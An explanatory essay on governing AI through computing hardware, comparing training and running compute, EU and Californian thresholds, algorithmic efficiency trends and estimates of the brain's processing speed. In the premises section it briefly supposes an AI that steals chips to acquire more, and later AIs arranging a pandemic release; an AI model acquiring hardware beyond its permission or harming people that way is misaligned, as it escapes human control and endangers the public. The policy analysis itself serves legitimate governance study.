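# Governing the computers that run AI when training is cheap

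## Training, running and the computing power each uses

Compute governance is the attempt to influence what people do with artificial intelligence by regulating the hardware that supplies its computing power, or "compute". A government might restrict exports of certain chips, inspect data centres, or require companies to report very large computing jobs. Most of the rules so far concern the training of new models, because training the leading systems has taken thousands of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. These rules would miss a very capable general AI if someone found a way to train it on modest hardware. Some researchers have suggested that authorities could then fall back on regulating the running of the finished AI, because running many copies at once might still take enough hardware to find and control. Whether this would work depends largely on the amounts of computing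 power involved.

### One model, trained once and run many times

A language model that a company uses to draft replies to customer complaints starts as a very long list of numbers, called parameters, set more or less at random, and its output is gibberish. Training software feeds it text with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make the prediction better. After trillions of rounds, the developer freezes the parameters and has a file that will work on any machine with enough memory. When a complaint comes in, the machine uses the frozen parameters to compute a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This is called inference, or running the model. A copy is one running instance of the model, working on its own task, and a company can start as many copies as its hardware will hold.

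By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of training text, and running takes about two per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. Suppose the complaints model has 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. Training then took about 6 × 10^24 operations, a 6 followed by 24 zeros. Reading and answering one complaint, at 500 tokens, takes about 10^14 operations. The company could handle about 60 billion complaints before running the model had used as much arithmetic as training it.

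Using a model once takes very little computing power compared with training it, at least for today's kinds of models. Running models takes a lot of hardware only when it happens on an enormous scale, and any plan to govern AI by regulating how models are run has to account for this.

### Work and speed

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Computing speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. The two units differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. Writers often confuse them, partly because both "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" are used for either one.

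The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has argued for treaty limits on training. As part of that argument, it calculated how long sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, would need to perform 10^24 FLOP. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on the 16-bit numbers common in AI work, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP takes about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, which is MIRI's answer of 730 days. The calculation assumes that the chips always run at top speed. Real training runs get perhaps a third to a half of that, which would stretch the two years to between four and six.

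Nvidia's H100 chip is the usual standard for measuring computing capacity, although Nvidia now makes better chips. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever hardware supplies it. An actor's running capacity is all the hardware it can use for inference at one time. The table compares the H100 with a gaming graphics card that Nvidia released in 2022 and a large AI data centre of 2026. The figures are approximate, and those for the data centre are round numbers for a site with a million H100-equivalents.

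| | RTX 4090 gaming card | One H100 | Large AI data centre, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^21 FLOP/s |
| Memory | 24 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes | 80 million gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 10^12 bytes/s | 3.4 × 10^12 bytes/s | 3 × 10^18 bytes/s |
| Power draw | 450 watts | 700 watts | about 1 gigawatt |
| Price | $1,600 at launch | about $30,000 | tens of billions of dollars |
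| Time to perform 10^25 FLOP at top speed | 3,800 years | 320 years | 3 hours |

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. The table includes it because the arithmetic units can't use numbers until they arrive, and for some jobs moving the numbers takes longer than calculating with them.

The table understates the gaming card's speed relative to the H100's, because it counts the H100's matrix units, circuits built for multiplying grids of numbers, but not the card's. On work that suits these circuits, the card runs about twice as fast as listed, which cuts the H100's lead from twelvefold to about sixfold. The H100 has only a little over three times the card's bandwidth, yet costs almost twenty times as much. The extra money mostly pays for more memory (over three times as much) and much faster links to neighbouring chips,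 which matter a great deal when thousands of chips have to train one model together.

### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for compute governance. AI development also needs data and algorithms, but people can copy these, and trained models, at no cost and send them anywhere. Chips are physical objects, and the paper identifies four properties that make them a good place to intervene.

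Large-scale AI work is detectable because it often uses thousands of specialised chips in one building and draws a lot of power from the grid. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller or a customs officer can stop someone from getting one, which is much harder to do with a file. They are quantifiable because authorities can count them and know how fast each one is. Their supply chain is also concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating the design of AI chips, their fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the same four properties and reports that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. A chokepoint is an input that an activity cannot do without and that comes from few enough suppliers or sites for authorities to control.

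The board considers frontier AI's need for compute more important than the other properties. It notes that the amount of compute used for training has doubled about every six months for a decade. Sastry and colleagues also say the other properties are valuable because compute is important to the best models. Counting chips would achieve little if anyone could build a leading system with a few of them.

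Not all of these properties hold at small scale. Only large clusters are detectable, as a single H100 uses less power than a kettle. Exclusion and concentration are strongest for data-centre chips, the only kind Sastry and colleagues mean by "AI chips". Gaming cards come from much the same factories, but shops sell them to anyone and a great many are already in people's homes. Only quantifiability holds as well for one chip as for a million, provided an inspector knows where the chip is. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone, largely to protect privacy, and named progress in algorithms and hardware as a threat to the whole approach. They also wrote that small uses of compute that pose major risks would probably need other remedies.

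None of the four properties is specific to training, although legislators chose to focus on it. Sastry and colleagues described both large-scale training and deployment as detectable, and they pointed out that a developer can run many copies of a model once it is deployed.

### The training thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of computation or hardware above which a legal duty applies. Training computation is attractive to measure because, as MIRI points out, a limit on it can be defined and enforced in advance, whereas nobody can know what a model can do until training has finished, and by then it may be too late.

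The United States federal government adopted such a threshold early. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s. A rule about running capacity would need a speed threshold like this one, but the order tied it to training too. Neither threshold is in force now, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a newer order that provides for voluntary national-security oversight of "covered frontier models" but does not require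 licensing.

In the European Union the figure is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The model then counts as one with systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. The provider can contest this by showing that the model's actual abilities do not warrant the label (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

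California returned to the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, which was enacted in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which further train an existing model. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have additional duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Illinois also uses the 10^26 figure, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and its act takes effect in January 2027.

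The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, California's of 10^26 and the revoked federal threshold of 10^26 all measure the computation used to train a model, not to run it. If two models took the same computation to train, the thresholds apply to them equally, even if one developer runs ten copies and the other runs ten million. When deciding whether to designate a model below the EU threshold, the Commission may consider how many users it has, but that number is a poor measure of computing power. California requires large developers to assess risks from using their own models internally, but only for models that have already crossed the training threshold.

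A fixed threshold can also become outdated, either by covering too many models or by missing risky ones. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments, worried that the threshold was stuck in 2023, had pressed the Commission for an update but had not received a commitment. An October 2025 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised the opposite concern about California's threshold, that better algorithms could put capable and risky models under 10^26, where the law would not apply to them. It cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time fell below the threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

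The second problem matters more for cheap training. MIRI cites research estimating that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. At threefold, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Legislators anticipated this. The Commission is responsible for amending the EU threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and from 2027 a California state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53. California's legislature also wrote into that law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws. Yearly reviews can keep up with a steady decline in the computation needed, but may not with a sudden drop of a hundredfold or more.

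### Brain-like AI

One route to such a drop is brain-like AI, which nobody has built. It would use learning principles like those of the human brain and learn from about as much experience as a person does. Some researchers, including Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of such systems, expect it to need little computing power to train, mainly because people learn from so little data. Someone reaching adulthood has heard perhaps a few hundred million words, while the developer of the complaints model above used 10 trillion tokens. If one H100 could keep up with one brain, which is assumed here only to make the estimate, thirty years of learning (about 10^9 seconds) would take roughly 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and a hundred H100s at top speed could do that much computation in about four months. One commenter on MIRI's proposal thought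 superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100, but gave no calculation.

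## The argument for governing running instead of training

The plan to control how many copies of a dangerous AI anyone can run, instead of who trains it, depends on five premises:

1. Training a dangerous AI is too cheap for authorities to police.
2. Each useful copy needs a non-trivial amount of computing capacity, c.
3. Serious harm takes many copies running at the same time. Call the number N.
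4. Hardware with a total capacity of N × c is visible to authorities.
5. Authorities can act on what they see.

If all five are true, authorities can prevent serious harm by limiting running capacity, even if thousands of groups can train the AI.

Premise 1 is the reason for wanting the plan. If it is false, rules on training still work, and limits on running are just a second layer of protection. The plan fails if any of the other four premises is false.

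### Why premises 2 to 5 all have to hold

Suppose, for illustration, that each copy needs one H100 and an attacker needs 100,000 copies to do serious harm. The attacker then has to find 100,000 H100s, which cost about $3 billion and draw 70 megawatts, about as much as 60,000 American homes. Authorities have a decent chance of noticing hardware on that scale.

Suppose better software lets each H100 run a hundred copies. The attacker then needs only 1,000 chips, which plenty of companies have. Or suppose ten copies, each on its own H100, are enough to do the harm. Ten H100s cost $300,000 and use about as much power as an electric shower. Even if the attacker needs 100,000 chips, spreading them over thousands of ordinary buildings might hide them. And if a hostile government keeps them all in one enormous data centre, other governments can see it but do little about it.

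What counts as "non-trivial" in premise 2 depends on how many copies the harm takes (N) and the smallest amount of hardware that authorities can reliably find and control (V). The plan requires N × c to be larger than V, where c is the hardware each copy needs. If V is 1,000 H100-equivalents and the harm takes 10,000 copies, each copy must need more than a tenth of an H100, which is roughly one gaming card. If the harm takes ten copies, each must need more than a hundred H100s.

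Seeing hardware and controlling it are separate premises because authorities can do either without the other. For example, a satellite can photograph a data centre that inspectors can't enter, and an export ban can stop a buyer from getting more chips even if nobody knows where the buyer's existing chips are.

Rules on training are meant to prevent the first copy of an AI from existing. Limits on running are meant to prevent the millionth, after the first copy and probably the first hundred already exist. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which is evidence of a chokepoint on the first copy. It isn't evidence for or against one on the millionth, because anyone who has the finished parameters can duplicate them at almost no cost. A limit on the millionth copy also has to keep working whatever the early copies do. Byrnes expects that an AI which steals some chips will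 use them to go after more, in which case the hardware an attacker owns at the start is a poor guide to how many copies will eventually run.

### How cheap training is

In premise 1, "cheap" means at most 10^24 FLOP, or about $2 million, assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed. The table uses the same assumptions for other amounts.

| Training computation | Rental cost | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
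|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 FLOP | $40,000 | 6 |
| 10^24 FLOP | $2 million | 290 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | $20 million | 2,900 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California threshold) | $200 million | 29,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | $2 billion | 290,000 |

These costs cover a single training run and exclude salaries and failed experiments. They fit what little the developers have disclosed. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, quoted by Willison, that training its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model took less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

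The strongest models are nowhere near cheap by this definition, although they take less computation than many people had thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives data on how Anthropic trains its models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be big enough to be dangerous.

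Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the computing power behind leading models, replied that "most" doesn't rule out the strongest models having used more. He guessed that matching Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP, even with the latest efficiency gains. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* had earlier put the largest models at around 10^27 FLOP, or 200,000 H100s for three months. Whichever figure is right, a leading model takes at least tens of times more computation than the 10^24 line, and probably a hundred times or more.

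How long that will last depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F like this:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in computation. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so the computation needed for a fixed level of capability falls about sixfold a year.

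At that rate, something that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about two and a half years. I would treat that date as approximate, as would Ho and colleagues.

 

Data were available for only three model families, all from Meta, and the estimates from them ranged from no decline to a fiftyfold decline a year.

Premise 1 is mostly about followers, who only have to match what a leader has already done. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the training compute they need falls. Its data gave an average reduction of about 60-fold a year and a median of 16-fold, and its author expects about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter objected that the result depends on two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which make later models look very efficient. Without them, the commenter argued,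 the estimate would probably fall back towards older estimates.

These gains may also fail to reach people with little hardware. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They ran small experiments on the period's key innovations and could explain less than a tenfold gain. In their summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they attribute most of the total to innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique might save 10% of the compute on a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

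Small training runs have still become much cheaper. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes compares OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent program that matches it for $73. He suggests that this 600-fold drop might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the software to the chips and 8× from better training data.

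*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how Magic, a small AI company, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. That run cost about $500,000. A run ten times larger cost about $4 million and beat every publicly available base model at predicting text. These prices exclude the further training needed to turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a capable agent. But the first stage of training a model close to the best open-weight ones is already cheap.

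So premise 1 is false for the strongest models of 2026, but within a few years it may be true for models with the same abilities. By then the leaders will probably have stronger models, but whether the followers' models are dangerous will depend on what those models can do, regardless of how far behind they are.

### Byrnes's case that one graphics card is enough

Byrnes does not rely on any of these trends. He thinks that people exaggerate them, and that better learning algorithms have cut the cost of training language models by less than a factor of ten since 2018. He expects a sudden drop in cost when someone discovers a different kind of AI.

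His main evidence is the human brain. He thinks the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across its surface, with a design that has to be simple enough to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes. With brains of that design, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. He argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating enormous amounts of human text, whereas a brain-like AI would work things out for itself, so it would need neither the text nor the data centres.

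Byrnes guesses that training such an AI from scratch would take a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so this comes to 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the first row of the table. One consumer graphics card might be enough, though training would be slow. He thinks developers would more likely use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that, so knowing where all the giant data centres are would help only a little in governing training.

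He expects running the AI to be just as undemanding. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave 75% odds that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed. By "human-level" he meant able to do science like the mathematician John von Neumann, a much higher bar than a human-equivalent copy has to meet. He wrote that if he is right, the technology will be "abundant and ungovernable" unless governments resort to something like totalitarian surveillance.

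This is the strongest position against governing running capacity, because it accepts premise 1 and disputes the rest. But small copies alone do not establish Byrnes's conclusion. A million copies on one gaming card each would still need a million cards, which would cost $1.6 billion at launch prices and draw 450 megawatts. His conclusion also requires either that a few copies be enough for a catastrophe or that the cards be too scattered for anyone to count, and he believes both.

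### Objections to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects a slower transition. He argues that people will have weaker versions of a powerful new kind of AI before anyone has the complete version. If those early versions are also inefficient, the first human-level system may need a huge cluster. That would give governments some warning and a chokepoint on the first copy, at least for a while.

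Byrnes had already answered a version of this in 2023. He argued that people do far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, so a start-up or a university group could easily find the algorithm first and would probably get the AI working on the machines it had. He also reads the history of language models as weak evidence that researchers quickly get close to a new method's efficiency limit. Magic's result looks to me like evidence against that, because this small company still found a tenfold saving years into the era of large language models.

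Other critics doubt that the undiscovered algorithm exists. One commenter pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, have matched it without clearly beating it, which suggests that they all face the same bottleneck and that most progress comes from scale. The same commenter cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Another commenter replied that the bottleneck might come from the general approach these designs share, as Byrnes would expect. The comparison can't settle this, because nobody has tested the kind of algorithm he has in mind.

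A more concrete objection concerns memory. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses. If a copy needs a one-byte parameter for each, it takes up 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times what an RTX 4090 holds. Byrnes thinks the brain stores far less learned information than its synapse count implies. If he is wrong, c could be more than a thousand H100s, and premise 2 would be well supported.

Byrnes's claim about training is less sensitive to errors in his estimates than his claim about running. One participant in the discussion put a human lifetime of learning at perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, fifteen times Byrnes's figure, and priced it at about $200,000 today and $30,000 in five years, which is still cheap. A fifteenfold error in the running estimate would matter much more, since it would raise the count from 10,000 gaming cards to 150,000.

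Some of his readers also worried that limits on training compute would push developers to look for efficient algorithms that make the limits useless.

The last objection is that the size of the smallest dangerous AI hardly matters. If a gaming PC can run a human-level AI, a large data centre can run something far more capable, and perhaps responsible governments and companies could use it to keep everyone else in check. On this view, the danger depends on how capable an attacker's AI is relative to the defenders'. Byrnes replies that some harms depend on absolute capability. One or a few AIs that can do original science could probably arrange the release of a new pandemic, even if more capable AIs are running elsewhere. The defenders might also have the better AI and not use it well. He notes that governments today have plenty of clever people and power but have not managed to ban research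 that makes viruses more dangerous.

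## Processing speed needed for one human-level copy

Premise 2 needs a value for c, the hardware that one copy takes up. Nobody has built a brain-like AI to measure, so researchers estimate c from the human brain. A brain can do all the intellectual work required of a human-equivalent copy, and it runs on about 20 watts. If a computer with a certain number of FLOP/s could do the same work in roughly the way the brain does, c would not have to be higher than that number.

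Much of the later work starts from an estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is steel. An engineer might calculate that 100,000 bricks would do the job of all that steel. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

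So the brain gives an upper bound on what the best possible program needs. People disagree about whether that bound also applies to real programs. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes describes two views. The first is that AI will easily beat the brain's efficiency, because evolution never selected people for writing code or inventing technology. The second is that AI will lag behind the brain for a long time, because evolution has filled it with finely tuned machinery that programmers will struggle to match. Byrnes mostly rejects the second view and has only limited sympathy for the first.

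*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a high estimate, as the pessimists do. It starts from Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s and raises it ten- to a hundredfold on the grounds that the brain is very efficient. This gives 10^24 FLOP per year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, for the tasks that are hardest to automate. Byrnes starts from the same report but adjusts the estimate downward.

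### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith used four methods and put the most weight on the one he calls mechanistic, which adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts. Neurons send each other electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, it makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The basic calculation is:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

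| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The synapse count assumes roughly 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The firing rate is lower than in many older estimates, which often assumed 10 or 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith relies on research into the brain's energy use, which found that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrodes also tend to pick up the busiest cells, so direct recordings may overstate the average.

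The FLOP per spike is the hardest figure to estimate. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. But the effect of a real spike builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and one researcher estimated that modelling this takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith used 100 as his high figure to allow for anything else he had missed.

None of these ranges is very wide by itself, but together they leave a ten-thousandfold gap.

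The calculation also has to cover the process that determines whether each neuron fires. The brain has far fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second, even when it is silent. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which again comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The top of the per-neuron range is roughly enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic description of a neuron's electrical behaviour that takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s. He thinks learning probably fits within the same whole-brain range, and that slower chemical signals and the brain's non-neuronal cells add little.

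More detailed models can require much more computation. Updating every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, would take 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, before counting the arithmetic in each one. One group trained an artificial neural network to imitate a single cortical neuron, and using a network like that for every neuron might take 10^21 FLOP/s. The requirement could also be lower, because many neurons may be redundant and evolution was limited to slow cells that fit inside a skull. Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower estimate more convincing, though he noted that it is easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

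Some of the disagreement in the literature comes from different assumptions about how often neurons fire. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, well above most of Carlsmith's range, but it assumes that neurons fire at their physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same formula gives about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

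*The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) puts a honeybee's brain at 10^10 FLOP/s with simple model neurons and 1.2 × 10^16 with Hodgkin–Huxley ones. The second figure is higher than Carlsmith's central estimate for a person. It looks like a mistake, because the calculation multiplies the FLOP/s needed for one neuron by the 10^10 total, which is already in FLOP/s. A bee has perhaps a million neurons, and at 1.2 million FLOP/s each they would need about 10^12 FLOP/s, which is still a hundred times the estimate with simple neurons.

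### Carlsmith's other three methods

The functional method starts with the processing speed a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations per second, assuming that its job is to detect edges and motion. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's figure implies 10^12 to 10^15. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Neural networks that predict its actual output take roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20, so the estimates based on the retina span eight orders of magnitude.

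Carlsmith also made an estimate based on the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up, he had to guess how much of the brain does the equivalent work and how much more computation the classifier would need to be as good as a person, and he called these guesses "very made-up". His middle guesses, 1% of the visual cortex and a hundredfold increase, give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

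Byrnes estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP for a step that he loosely compares to having one thought. If the brain's language areas are a tenth of a cortex running at 10^14 FLOP/s, they would use ten times as much in the 0.3 seconds a thought might take. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain efficiency and AI, replied that GPT-3's figure should be closer to 8 × 10^11 and that the brain's might be lower, which would make the two roughly equal. They still disagreed about how much the language areas accomplish with that computation, and GPT-3 was much less capable than a person.

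The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A machine running on the brain's 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation on 8-bit numbers erases eight bits, the limit is around 10^21 FLOP/s. This would be a firm limit if brains worked like ordinary computers, but in theory a system can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still thinks the true requirement is probably below the limit, partly because several experts were confident that it is.

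Some people also use Landauer's principle to argue for high estimates, assuming that evolution got fairly close to the limit. Byrnes objects that much of the brain's energy goes to moving signals around. A long nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length to deliver one spike, without calculating anything.

The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links in a network followed each second. It counts each spike through a synapse as one link followed, which gives the brain 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight top supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and a brain with the same ratio would have 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

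AI Impacts considers this estimate relatively independent of those that count computation. But the brain's score is the number of synapses multiplied by firing rate, as in the mechanistic method, and the factor of 500 to 600 comes from how engineers happen to build supercomputers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, made his own rough comparison and thought the brain's communication was no better than that of a V100, an older Nvidia chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s.

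Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and he put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he stressed that the science is "very far from settled".

Estimates have continued to differ since. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses his 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17. Research on brain emulation, which aims to copy a brain's internal workings as well as its abilities, has not resolved the question either. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that researchers still don't know which biological details a faithful emulation has to include.

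### How Byrnes gets to 10^14

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and makes several changes. He thinks there are about 10^14 synapses, not 10^15. He traces the higher number to an unexplained figure in a talk and to a calculation that gave every neuron as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He also prefers a firing rate of 0.1 spikes per second to 1. These changes give 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses each second, compared with up to 10^15 in Carlsmith's estimate.

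Next, he allows one FLOP per spike instead of Carlsmith's high figure of 100. He cites a model of cortical neurons in which the important operations are little more than logical ANDs and ORs, which might each take much less than one FLOP. This brings the total to 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

His next step is the most important and the least certain. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also get the same answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, but this is thousands of times slower. Byrnes thinks imitating neurons one by one is like simulating the calculator. Someone who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for a graphics card and perhaps use 100 times less computation, though Byrnes admits he gives no justification for that number.

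He later gave the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing it exactly on a PC required about 3 gigahertz, a thousand times as much. But in the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs had run less exact imitations of the console that played the same games well.

Byrnes also expects that leaving out abilities such as smell would reduce the processing needed somewhat, and that a design better suited to science might reduce it more. He concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is "a very conservative upper bound". One RTX 4090 gaming card runs at about that speed.

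If the factor of 100 is right, his steps lead to a figure closer to 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s, and 10^14 is a generous estimate. But the factor may partly count the same saving twice. One FLOP per spike is a drastic simplification of a synapse, much further from the biology than a transistor-by-transistor simulation is from a calculator. Another hundredfold saving would require most of the brain's spikes to be unnecessary for the work a copy does. That could be true, but the calculator example doesn't show it.

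Byrnes gave 75% odds that a single RTX 4090 would be enough to run a human-level AI about three years after people widely know how to build one. He gave 85% odds that a high-end gaming PC sold in 2033 could run one at no less than a fifth of human speed. He stood by both figures in 2024, and in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he still expected something like one gaming card to be enough.

He also listed ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, starting with the likeliest:

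- Researchers could miss an important principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with huge amounts of computation, and nobody might find the principle even several years later.
- There could be a problem that he or everyone else has not thought of.
- His estimate of the memory an AI needs could be badly wrong.
- People could build an AI in which a small part does all the useful work and the rest is waste. He considers this unlikely to last, because someone would probably strip out the waste within about three years.
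- Cannell could be right that training takes about a thousand graphics chips, because of memory limits.

Cannell's objection weakens Byrnes's view of running costs less than it seems to, because in *Brain efficiency* Cannell expects those thousand chips to run about a thousand copies of one shared brain-sized network, or roughly one chip per copy. Byrnes lowered his odds a little after hearing Cannell's criticisms.

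If c is a thousand times higher than estimated, one copy would need about a hundred H100s instead of one gaming card. Those would cost around $3 million, which a company could afford but a hobbyist could not.

### Forecasts and lower guesses

A group of forecasters has arrived at a similar number. Anthony's *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the computing speed that human-level AI will need five years after its first demonstration. When Byrnes wrote in January 2023, the median of 108 forecasters was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 300 H100s, which he thought was at least 3,000 times too high. The median had fallen to 1.6 × 10^17 by autumn 2024 and to 1.1 × 10^17, with 122 forecasters, by about the end of that year.

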